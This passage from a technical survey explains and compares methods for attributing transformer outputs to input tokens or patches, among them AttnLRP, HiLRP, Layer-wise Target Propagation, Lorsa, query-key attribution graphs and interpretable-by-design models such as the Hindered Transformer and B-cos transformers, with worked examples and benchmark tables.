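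The γ-rule reduces the noise that arises when large contributions nearly cancel. If two positive inputs contribute 50 and −49 to an output of 1 with a relevance of 1, the ordinary rule gives them relevances of 50 and −49. The γ-rule first increases the positive weights. If γ is 0.25, they grow by 25 percent, so the contributions become 62.5 and −49, and the relevances 4.6 and −3.6. The relevances still add up to 1, but a small change in the network now affects them less. Achtibat and colleagues found this noise mainly in vision transformers, so they used the γ-rule only in those models. Adding it to the method with constant attention weights raised the result from 2.53 to 6.06, and adding the rules for queries and keys raised it by only another 0.13.

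Finding the best value of γ requires tuning, which Achtibat and colleagues list as an open problem. KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions from many runs on masked inputs, scored 4.71 on the vision transformer, beating the original method of Ali and colleagues but not the versions with the γ-rule.

In language models, the attention rules seem to matter more. Achtibat and colleagues also checked how often the highest-scoring token belonged to the correct answer in a passage. For Flan-T5-XL, the figure was 91 percent with constant attention weights and 94 percent with AttnLRP. For Mixtral 8x7B, it rose from 50 to 96 percent. Mixtral's MLPs include a softmax that chooses between subnetworks, so its attention heads may not account for the whole gain. This is a rough check of faithfulness, because the model might also have used words outside the marked answer.

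AttnLRP takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass and also assigns relevance to individual neurons in the same pass. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", it identified a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold places. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strengthened another that they had linked to sweets. The model then continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

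### Relevance and the effect of removing a word

You et al. found that, in BERT, a method that holds attention weights constant predicted the effect of removing a token better than AttnLRP did. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted score and calculated its linear correlation with the relevance scores. The result may seem surprising, because removing a token changes where heads attend.

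| Method | Correlation, single sentences | Correlation, full reviews | Area, single sentences | Area, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Measured effect of removing each word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

The two columns on the right give the area between the removal curves, as in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues. By this measure, AttnLRP was slightly better on single sentences and slightly worse on full reviews. Ranking words by the measured effect of removing each one alone did worse than both relevance methods, by a wide margin on full reviews. Redundancy could explain this, because removing one of several words of praise may change little even if a good ranking would put them all first. A low correlation with single removals therefore doesn't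 prove that a method ranks the words badly.

You et al. also replaced AttnLRP's softmax rule with constant weights in only some layers. The correlation with single removals improved most when these were the middle and later layers. They suggest that the softmax rule fails because it relies on the slope at the current matching scores. If several tokens have large but similar scores, the slope is a poor guide to what would happen if one token were removed.

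In the example with two heads and two patches, masking patch A caused a similar jump in the "beagle" score, of 1.47. The relevance that reaches A's key describes the effect of a small change in that key, so it may be very different from 1.47.

### Rules for windowed and linear attention

Many newer vision transformers don't let every patch attend to every other. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, and EfficientViT uses linear attention, which has no softmax. Both also reduce the number of positions as the network gets deeper. Rollout doesn't apply to these models, and AttnLRP has no rules for some of their operations.

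Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduce these designs to four kinds of operation:

- Linear maps divide relevance in proportion to contributions, using the γ-rule.
- Products of two quantities that depend on the input treat one as a constant and pass all relevance through the other.
- Normalisation and gating treat the divisor or the gate as a constant.
- Operations that only move numbers around, such as splitting a vector among heads or cutting an image into windows, move relevance back the same way.

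If each operation conserves relevance, any sequence of them does too. Swin, for example, merges four neighbouring patches by joining their vectors end to end and applying a linear map. Joining only rearranges numbers, so the method can divide the result among the four patches just as it divides the output matrix's result among heads. If all of a new model's operations belong to the four kinds, they need to be labelled, but no new derivation is needed.

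Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on 100 images, using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. They divided the total relevance at the pixels by the class score, which would give 1 if relevance were exactly conserved. They also measured how often the pixel with the highest relevance fell on the object.

| Model | AttnLRP, sum | AttnLRP, on object | HiLRP, sum | HiLRP, on object |
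|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The zeros come from normalisation layers that AttnLRP's rules did not cover, where ordinary gradients cancel as described above. The maps still usually peaked on the object, so nobody would notice the problem by looking at them. But finding the object is an easy test here because the objects are large and centred. Nishankar and colleagues report that a fixed blob in the middle of the image already does very well.

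HiLRP's sums are also well below 1. Its rules conserve relevance almost exactly at the level of tokens, but much of it is lost between the tokens and the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this loss to their use of the γ-rule in the layers that turn pixels into tokens. On EfficientViT-B1, 87 percent of the class score is missing from the map.

They therefore added a comparison with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an image region over many orders of adding the regions. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with estimated Shapley values was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin and PVT-v2, the difference between HiLRP and Grad-CAM was within the margin of error. These results come from 50 images with 64 orders each.

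HiLRP treats attention weights as constants because this kept 0.82 of the relevance in tests, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. The choice makes HiLRP worse at locating objects on the standard ViT-Base, where its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object for 70 percent of images, compared with 78 percent for AttnLRP. The four rules also don't fully cover MobileViT-v2, because its normalisation over the whole image makes every location depend on all the others.

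### Following a target vector backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes a vector backwards through a language model instead of relevance scores. The vector starts as the direction in the final residual stream that raises the score of the word to be explained. At each layer, LTP calculates which direction in the layer's input would have the same effect, treating much of the computation as fixed. When the vector reaches the input, each token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector at that position.

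In each head, LTP calculates separate vectors for the value, the query and the key and combines them with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. AttnLRP's rules produce the same proportions, because they give half of the relevance to the value and divide the other half between the query and the key. LTP also uses AttnLRP's approximation of the softmax.

Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with factual statements, questions about a passage and film reviews. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, then ran a second test that kept only those tokens. The table shows the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, where higher is better. DePass, one of the other methods, splits the model's vectors into parts and passes each part forwards.

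| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last layer's attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Averaged attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP came first on all three tasks, although averaged attention was close behind on questions, where the answer usually depends on one short span. The lead was much larger on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. But the comparison doesn't include AttnLRP or any other form of relevance propagation. Since LTP divides credit among queries, keys and values in the same way as AttnLRP, its lead may come more from that shared approach than from any improvement on it.

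LTP is much faster than methods that test each component separately. LTP processed the questions in 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for DePass and 5,371 for activation patching, which overwrites one component at a time and reruns the model.

The same backward pass can score heads. In the task with Mary and John, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 heads of the Llama model with the effects measured by activation patching. The two had a linear correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order means little.

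The weights for values, queries and keys are adjustable, and the best setting depends on what is being scored. On the factual statements, token scores were most faithful when values and the corresponding part of the MLP got 50 to 70 percent of the weight, while scores for heads and neurons were best at about 20 percent. Jantsch and colleagues chose 50 percent as a compromise.

### What does conservation guarantee?

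Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the patches. A method that gave each of the 196 patches 1/196 of the "beagle" score would satisfy conservation regardless of what the patches showed.

Real rules are less arbitrary, but they still involve choices that the model doesn't determine. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, splitting the relevance equally at each step gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Both splits add up to 24, and so would giving each number 8. Yet the two networks compute the same function, and replacing any one of the numbers with zero would lower the output by 24.

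To test whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two versions of a small model that recognises handwritten digits. Both used linear attention and the same weights, but they multiplied queries, keys and values in a different order. The two versions always gave the same output, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of 0.79. The scores' correlation with the effect of removing each pixel was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave both versions identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the same effects, so a method can be consistent between equivalent models without being faithful. The softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this reordering, so the experiment can't show how large the problem is there.

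The softmax introduces a similar ambiguity. In the earlier example, matching scores of 0 and 1.1 gave attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and AttnLRP assigned a relevance of 0.21 to the second score. Scores of −1.1 and 0 would give the same attention weights and the same output, but AttnLRP would assign the 0.21 to the first score instead.

Treating the attention weights as constants avoids this ambiguity and loses no relevance at the softmax. But the relevance scores can then add up exactly to the "beagle" score while the sand, which directed attention to the ear, gets none of it.

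## Can heads be replaced by units that are easier to trace?

Relevance propagation can show that a patch supported "beagle" through a particular head, but that head may perform several functions or share one with other heads. Some researchers therefore train a replacement for the attention layer, made of smaller units that are each meant to do one thing. Others keep the original heads and use features to describe what information the heads carry and why they attend to particular tokens.

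### Thousands of small heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, propose Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) as a substitute for a language model's attention layer. A Lorsa head computes attention weights from queries and keys like an ordinary head. But it reads only one number $v_h(j)$ from each position, where an ordinary head might read 64, and it always writes along the same direction in the residual stream. How far it writes along that direction at position $i$ is its activation:

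$$z_h(i) = \sum_j a_h(i,j)\, v_h(j)$$

Suppose a Lorsa head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values at those tokens are 5, 1 and 0. Its activation is 3.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.7, nearly all of it from the first token. He et al. call this breakdown the z pattern. Because the head's output always has the same direction, one number per token fully describes what the head added.

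At each position, the Lorsa layer keeps only the heads with the highest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and that of the original layer. Training does not assign roles to the heads, but limiting how many can be active at a time is meant to make them specialise.

| Model | Heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active at each position | Parameters per layer | Lorsa parameters per layer |
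|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6,144 | 64 | 2.25 million | 18 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32,768 | 128 | 64 million | 512 million |

Separate query and key matrices for every Lorsa head would take too many parameters, and shortening the queries and keys made the results much worse. Groups of 64 heads in Pythia, and 128 in Llama, therefore share the same queries and keys. This leaves 96 different attention maps per layer in Pythia and 256 in Llama, eight times as many as in the original models.

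### What the small heads do

Many Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M are narrower versions of heads that researchers had already described. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence, as in the "Zorvik" example, and Lorsa has separate ones for last names, abbreviations and the word "you". In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report induction heads that work on characters instead of whole tokens.

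In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of heads for arithmetic. When the prompt is "36 + 62 =", three heads carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three more heads identify the second number, 62, in the same way.

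To measure how easy Lorsa heads are to understand, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each head from examples and then use the description to predict the head's behavior on other text. They did the same for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to rebuild the attention layer's output from a dictionary of features. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, the SAE scored higher in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference, so Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as SAE features.

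He and colleagues also calculated how many original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of each Lorsa head in Pythia. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. For example, the Lorsa head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads as about 25 percent, which doesn't match this breakdown.

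This looks like evidence of attention superposition, but both of the original heads behind the "you" head already perform induction. Luger and colleagues were looking for a different kind of case, in which no single head makes sense alone. The training also determines how the layer's output is divided into units, so a unit that spans two heads may reflect that division more than the model's own organisation.

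### What the substitute gets wrong

For a single layer, the original head contributions add up exactly to the output, while Lorsa only approximates it. He et al. found that Lorsa failed to reproduce 11.3 percent of the variation in the original output when its query and key matrices were trained from random values, 11.2 percent when they were trained starting from the original matrices, and 12.4 percent when the original matrices were kept unchanged.

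The more accurate versions therefore attend somewhat differently from the original heads. Brunner and colleagues showed that different attention weights can produce the same output while dividing the credit differently, so Lorsa could match a layer's output closely and still credit the wrong tokens. One could check this by adding up each token's contribution through all the Lorsa heads and comparing it with the exact total from the original heads.

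He and colleagues list several other limits. Heads that share queries and keys may not be independent units. The method treats one layer at a time, so it can't find a function that heads in different layers perform together. Early attempts also failed to find pairs of Lorsa heads in which one shapes the other's queries or keys. That dependence is a large part of what makes stacked layers hard to trace. In a two-layer model, He and colleagues did recover the steps of induction after replacing both the attention layers and the MLPs.

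### Attention outputs use few dimensions

Most Lorsa heads are also never active, which wastes much of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. An attention layer writes vectors of full width, but they vary mainly along a limited number of directions.

Their measure, the effective rank, estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. They calculate the strength of the variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions, turn the strengths into shares $p_k$ that sum to 1, and take

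$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 2, but with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 it is only about 1.4. In several families of language models, the effective rank of attention outputs was around 60 percent of the width, compared with around 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1 percent of the dimensions were enough to recover over 99 percent of the performance lost by removing the attention output, while MLP outputs needed 95.3 percent.

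A dictionary usually starts training with features that point in random directions. Features that lie largely outside the space that the attention layer uses may never become active. Wang and colleagues instead started the features inside that space and used an optimiser that updates only the active ones. In a dictionary of one million features, the share that never became active fell from 87 percent to below 1 percent. They stress that they have shown a correlation between low rank and inactive features but have not established the cause.

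Starting Lorsa inside the used space also left fewer heads inactive and improved reconstruction. But this version starts each group of Lorsa heads from the weights of one original head, which could make the final units resemble the original heads more than they otherwise would. The number of units found to span several heads may therefore depend on how training begins.

### Which heads carried a link between two features

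Another approach keeps the model's heads but breaks up the vectors they move. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which represent a model's computation on one prompt as a network of features, with links showing how much one feature contributed to another. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which imitate an MLP using features, and freezes the attention weights. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt because error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss.

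A link between features at different positions must pass through attention, but the original graphs show only the total over all heads. They don't show each head's share or why the heads attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic added both.

Suppose a source feature at position $j$ has activation $f_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a target feature one layer later, at position $i$, has activation $f_t$ and direction $d_t$. The part of the link that passes through attention is

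$$\sum_h f_s\, f_t\; a_h(i,j)\,\big(d_s W_V^h W_O^h \cdot d_t\big)$$

Each term is a head loading, the amount that one head contributed to the link. It resembles the head contribution $c_h(i,j)$, but it measures only the effect of one feature of the source vector along one target feature. For example, suppose the activations are 2 and 3. If head 1 has an attention weight of 0.5 and the product in brackets is 0.4, its loading is 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. If head 2 has a weight of 0.25 and a product of −0.2, its loading is −0.3. Together, the two heads contribute 0.9 to the link.

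The formula requires a single attention layer between the two features, so Kamath and colleagues train a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each link has 12 head loadings, plus one term for the MLP and one for the bypass. Following a chain of features through five layers involves 60 head loadings, whereas a single link across all five could follow any of $13^5$ = 371,293 routes.

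They also tried multitoken transcoders and dictionaries of attention outputs. Both keep links short, but their errors built up across the layers. Dictionaries of the residual stream had smaller errors overall, but their links through MLPs are no longer linear, so these links may describe only how the model responds to small changes around the given prompt.

### Why a head attended where it did

The query and the key behind a head's matching score are both linear functions of the vectors at their positions, once the divisor in layer normalisation is held fixed. If a dictionary writes each vector as a sum of features, the score therefore splits into one term for every pair of features:

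$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; d_m W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top d_n^\top$$

Here $m$ runs over the features at the query's position and $n$ over those at the key's position. The dictionary's constant term and its reconstruction error count as two extra features on each side, so the terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this query-key attribution.

They applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5 with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph linked the first "Sally" directly to the prediction. That link is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

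Kamath and colleagues used the head loadings to find the small set of heads that carried the link. These heads' attention scores came mainly from features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. At an earlier layer, other heads had attended from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and recorded that this name followed "Aunt". The earlier heads' scores came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key.

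The first "Aunt" therefore has the same role as the first "Zor" in the "Zorvik" example, which gets little or no credit when attention is frozen. Query-key attribution identifies this kind of influence but doesn't convert it into a share of the output. Its terms add up to a head's matching score, while the contributions through values add up to the score for the next word, and the method has no rule for combining the two into one number per token.

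Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to compute keys. When they removed these features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, but needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

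### Competition between positions

The terms explain a matching score but not the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at all other positions. Another of their examples helps show the difference. The prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B".

Kamath and colleagues found that the heads behind this answer are always inclined to attend to content marked by a "correct answer" feature. The inclination becomes stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppose one such head has these scores, with the division before the softmax already done:

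| Source of the score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant part of the query and "correct answer" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Multiple-choice answer needed" and "correct answer" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

If the "correct answer" feature were equally active at all three options, B's score would still be 3.5, with the same breakdown, but its attention weight would fall to 0.33. To explain the weight of 0.91, we also need to know why A and C scored low. Kamath and colleagues can break down the scores at every position, but they have to find by hand which low scores mattered.

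They tested their account by weakening the "correct answer" features at B, and in further runs by also strengthening them at A or C. They report that the changes in the model's answer supported their account. They couldn't find out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph showed that the feature drew on information from the question, but error nodes hid the steps in between. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar weakness in another method that builds graphs from features, where removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model.

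### When only the heads differ

Kamath and colleagues describe a case where knowing which token mattered was not enough to explain the model's answer. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when "yellow" was changed to "red". In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from the word "banana", but the features at that word did not differ in a way that explained the opposite answers.

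The difference came from two sets of heads. One set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and its output marked the statement as plausible. The other did so when they clashed, and its output marked the statement as discordant. The query-key terms for "yellow" and "banana" raised the first set's attention scores and lowered the second's, while the terms for "red" and "banana" did the opposite.

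Kamath and colleagues then used the "yellow" prompt but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention moved from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Strengthening the output of even one such head reversed the answer. The same heads seemed to distinguish a correct sum from a wrong one, such as 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

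These heads behaved consistently in both tasks, but Kamath and colleagues generally name a head only for its role on the prompt they are studying. This caution seems sensible because Luger and colleagues later found that a head known for its role in answering multiple-choice questions also had many other functions.

### Removing connections instead of replacing heads

Attention can be hard to interpret even with a single head per layer. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer of this kind to add two-digit numbers. The model spread information about each token over all positions, and they found its attention maps extremely difficult to interpret.

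One remedy is to train a finished model further so that it uses fewer connections. Each attention weight gets a gate, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and the key. A closed gate sets the weight to exactly zero. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the model's prediction error stays below a set limit. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights can sum to less than 1, and a head can attend to nothing.

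In GPT-2, 0.22 percent of the attention weights remained, and the average prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44 percent remained, and the error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90 percent of the model's preference for the correct answer on specific tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. Each link in their attribution graphs also involved fewer heads.

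However, the further training changes the model, so a simple explanation of the sparse version may not describe how the original reached the same answer. Similarly, a Lorsa layer does not have to divide the work as the original heads did. GPT-2 also processed only 64 tokens at a time in this experiment, compared with 197 positions in ViT-Base.

### Later work, and work on images

In 2026, He and colleagues' group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders so that a graph contains units for both attention and MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that produces such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. For each Lorsa head, the tool shows which tokens contributed to the activation and which pairs of features made the head attend to those tokens. The announcement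 gives no measurements of how faithful these graphs are.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits matching scores into understandable parts, but it looks for small groups of directions within a head's own queries and keys. A score is high when a query and a key align in one of these groups. The method shows how much of a score the known groups leave unexplained, which would help us judge whether an explanation of a head is complete.

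All of these experiments used language models. Some related methods handle images but replace only the MLPs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a transcoder for each MLP of a model that answers questions about images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for transformers that generate images. In one of the image generators, the transcoders had larger normalised errors for image tokens (0.04 to 0.23) than for text tokens (0.001 to 0.029), even though they used more features for each image token. If attention outputs show the same pattern, Lorsa may be less accurate for a vision transformer than for a language model.

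Lorsa would also leave the problem of stacked layers unsolved. A z pattern in the tenth layer divides a head's activation among positions in that layer's input, so finding the patches that contributed to the activation would still require tracing back through the nine earlier layers.

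## Can a transformer be built so that each patch's contribution is visible?

A sparse replacement still has to imitate a model that was not designed to be traced. Another approach is to change the architecture before training so that each patch's share of the class score can be read off as the model runs. The Hindered Transformer does this by stopping patches from exchanging information. B-cos transformers let patches exchange information but make every step an exact linear map for a given image.

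### From the ordinary block to the Hindered Transformer

Jeanneret and colleagues first change the ordinary block so that only the CLS position uses attention. The patch positions skip the attention block, so the vector at the ear position depends only on the ear's pixels. The locality condition therefore holds in every layer, not just the first.

The MLP still mixes the patches' contributions when it processes the CLS vector, so in the final design the CLS vector skips the MLP as well. It also no longer attends to itself, so nothing transforms a contribution after a layer has added it.

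Let $z_l$ be the CLS vector before layer $l$, and $p_l(j)$ the vector at patch position $j$. Leaving out normalisation and biases, each layer computes

$$z_{l+1} = z_l + \sum_j \sum_h a_h^l(j)\,p_l(j)\,W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}$$

$$p_{l+1}(j) = p_l(j) + \text{MLP}_l\big(p_l(j)\big)$$

The inner sum over heads in the first line is patch $j$'s total for that layer, $C_l(j)$, just as in the single-layer split. Since layers only ever add to the CLS vector, its final value is the starting vector plus all these totals. If $w$ is the classifier's vector for "beagle", the class score is

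$$w\cdot z_L = w\cdot z_0 + \sum_j \sum_l w\cdot C_l(j)$$

Each patch's entry in the attribution map is the sum of its terms over the layers. Jeanneret and colleagues divide the starting vector and the biases equally among the patches, so that the map's entries add up to the score. If the model normalises the final CLS vector before classifying it, as an ordinary vision transformer does, the split also has to treat the divisor used in that normalisation as fixed.

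The base version of the Hindered Transformer, HiT-B, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768, like ViT-Base. But a patch's information can pass through attention only once in HiT-B, so it has 12 × 12 = 144 routes to the output, compared with an enormous number in ViT-Base. The formula already sums over heads, so there is no need to list the routes individually.

### Accuracy and pooling

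HiT-B classifies 75.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1 percent for DeiT-B and 83.6 percent for DeiT3-B, two ordinary vision transformers of similar size. Jeanneret and colleagues trained HiT-B with DeiT3's code and a similar set-up, so the 8.6-point gap with DeiT3-B is probably the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost with HiT's design. On five smaller datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and pets, HiT-B was 5.1 to 6.8 points less accurate than DeiT-B.

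Even this accuracy depends on merging patches. HiT-B starts with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 784 positions. At two points in the network, it averages the vectors in each 2 by 2 block of positions into one, leaving 196 positions and then 49. Without this pooling, accuracy drops to 71.5 percent.

After both pooling steps, each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The map traces credit back to the original patches by dividing each pooled position's credit equally among the four positions that formed it. Suppose one of the four shows the dog's ear and the others show sand, and the averaged vector gets a credit of 1 because of the ear. Each of the four then gets 0.25. The total for the square is still right, but the detail inside it is lost. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the last layers contribute most to the score, which means that much of the map comes from these large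 squares.

Replacing average pooling with a convolution, which combines each 3 by 3 neighbourhood using learned weights, recovers more accuracy. In an 18-layer version trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), it raised accuracy from 65.6 to 75.9 percent. But the neighbourhoods overlap, so a late position no longer corresponds to a separate square of the image. Because convolutions mix the patches again, Jeanneret and colleagues left them out of their main design.

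Some of the gap may come from training rather than the design. Training the small version for 600 epochs instead of 300 raised its accuracy from 69.3 to 71.4 percent, and Jeanneret and colleagues believe the model had still not converged.

### Are the maps faithful?

Jeanneret and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests on HiT-B's own maps and on rollout and Grad-CAM maps for the same model. These are the ImageNet results with black fill.

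| Map | Insertion, with pooling | Insertion, without pooling | Deletion, without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Rollout | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Patches never attend to each other in this model, so rollout has no mixing between patches to account for and reduces to averaging the attention weights. Its low score must therefore come from leaving out the values, the differences between heads and the class being explained.

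Grad-CAM came much closer on the smaller datasets. On the pet photographs with blurred fill, Grad-CAM and the model's own maps both scored 0.60 for insertion. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest this is because Grad-CAM uses only the last layer, which accounts for most of the model's output on those datasets.

Randomising the model's parameters also changed the maps substantially, as it should. On the bird dataset, the map's centre of mass fell inside the box around the bird in 93.4 percent of images but, as with the car and the road, landing on the object doesn't show that a map is faithful.

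### What the sum leaves out

The split is exact only when the attention weights are held fixed. If we kept their values from the original run and removed what any set of patches had contributed, the score would fall by exactly the sum of those patches' entries (apart from pooling, the shared constants and any final normalisation). This is not guaranteed in an ordinary vision transformer, because its MLPs combine information from several patches.

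Covering a patch and rerunning the model can give a different result from the map, because it can change the attention weights. Suppose a Hindered Transformer has two layers. In the first, the sand adds nothing to the "beagle" score but changes the CLS vector, which changes the second layer's query. The second layer then gives the ear a weight of 0.8. If the ear's value is worth 2, the ear contributes 1.6. With the sand covered, the ear's weight is 0.5, so it contributes 1.0. The map gives the sand a score of zero, although covering it lowers the "beagle" score by 0.6.

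The design does limit how such effects can arise. In an ordinary transformer, the sand could also have changed the ear's key and value through earlier layers. Here, without pooling, the ear's key and value depend on the ear alone, so the sand can affect the ear's weight only through the CLS query and competition in the softmax. The map shows what each patch added, but explaining why the model gave each patch its weight would require examining those two influences separately.

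### Keeping the mixing but making it linear

B-cos transformers let every patch attend to every other. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, build every component so that, for a given image $x$, the whole network amounts to multiplying $x$ by one matrix:

$$y(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The matrix $W(x)$ depends on the image. Each pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times the matching entry of $W(x)$, and these contributions add up to the score.

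Attention fits this scheme with little change because it is already linear when the attention weights are held fixed, regardless of the number of heads. The MLP is harder to adapt.

A B-cos unit replaces the ordinary neuron. It scales its weight vector to length 1, which gives $\hat w$, and multiplies the usual dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

$$\hat w \cdot x \;\times\; |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

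Suppose $B = 2$ and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), they point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. If the weights are (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A unit cannot output more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights line up with the input.

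This limit makes the explanation readable. Many networks can be written as an image-dependent matrix, but the resulting maps are very noisy for ordinary networks. To give the right class a high score, a B-cos network has to align its weights with patterns typical of that class. As a result, the row of $W(x)$ for a class often resembles the object when displayed as a colour picture.

The matrix is exact for the given image, but it treats the cosines and attention weights as constants. In the example with weights (0.6, 0.8), the two inputs get credits of 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 2.56, a drop of 2.44 instead of 1.8. Treating the cosines as constants amounts to the ratio rule that DecompX applies to MLPs, and it has the same weakness. But a B-cos network learns under this constraint, whereas DecompX applies the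 rule to a network trained without it.

With B-cos units, unlike with an ordinary output matrix, removing one head can also change how much another head contributes to the output. This is because the output step depends on the angle between its weights and the joined vector from all the heads. The heads' contributions add up only if the cosines are held fixed.

### How well B-cos transformers perform

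Böhle, Fritz and Schiele placed their B-cos transformers on top of the first 13, 38 or 87 layers of a trained convolutional network, and left those layers unchanged. The ordinary transformers they compared these with used an ordinary version of the same network. The B-cos models were at least as accurate in almost every configuration, although they warn that such comparisons depend heavily on how the models are trained.

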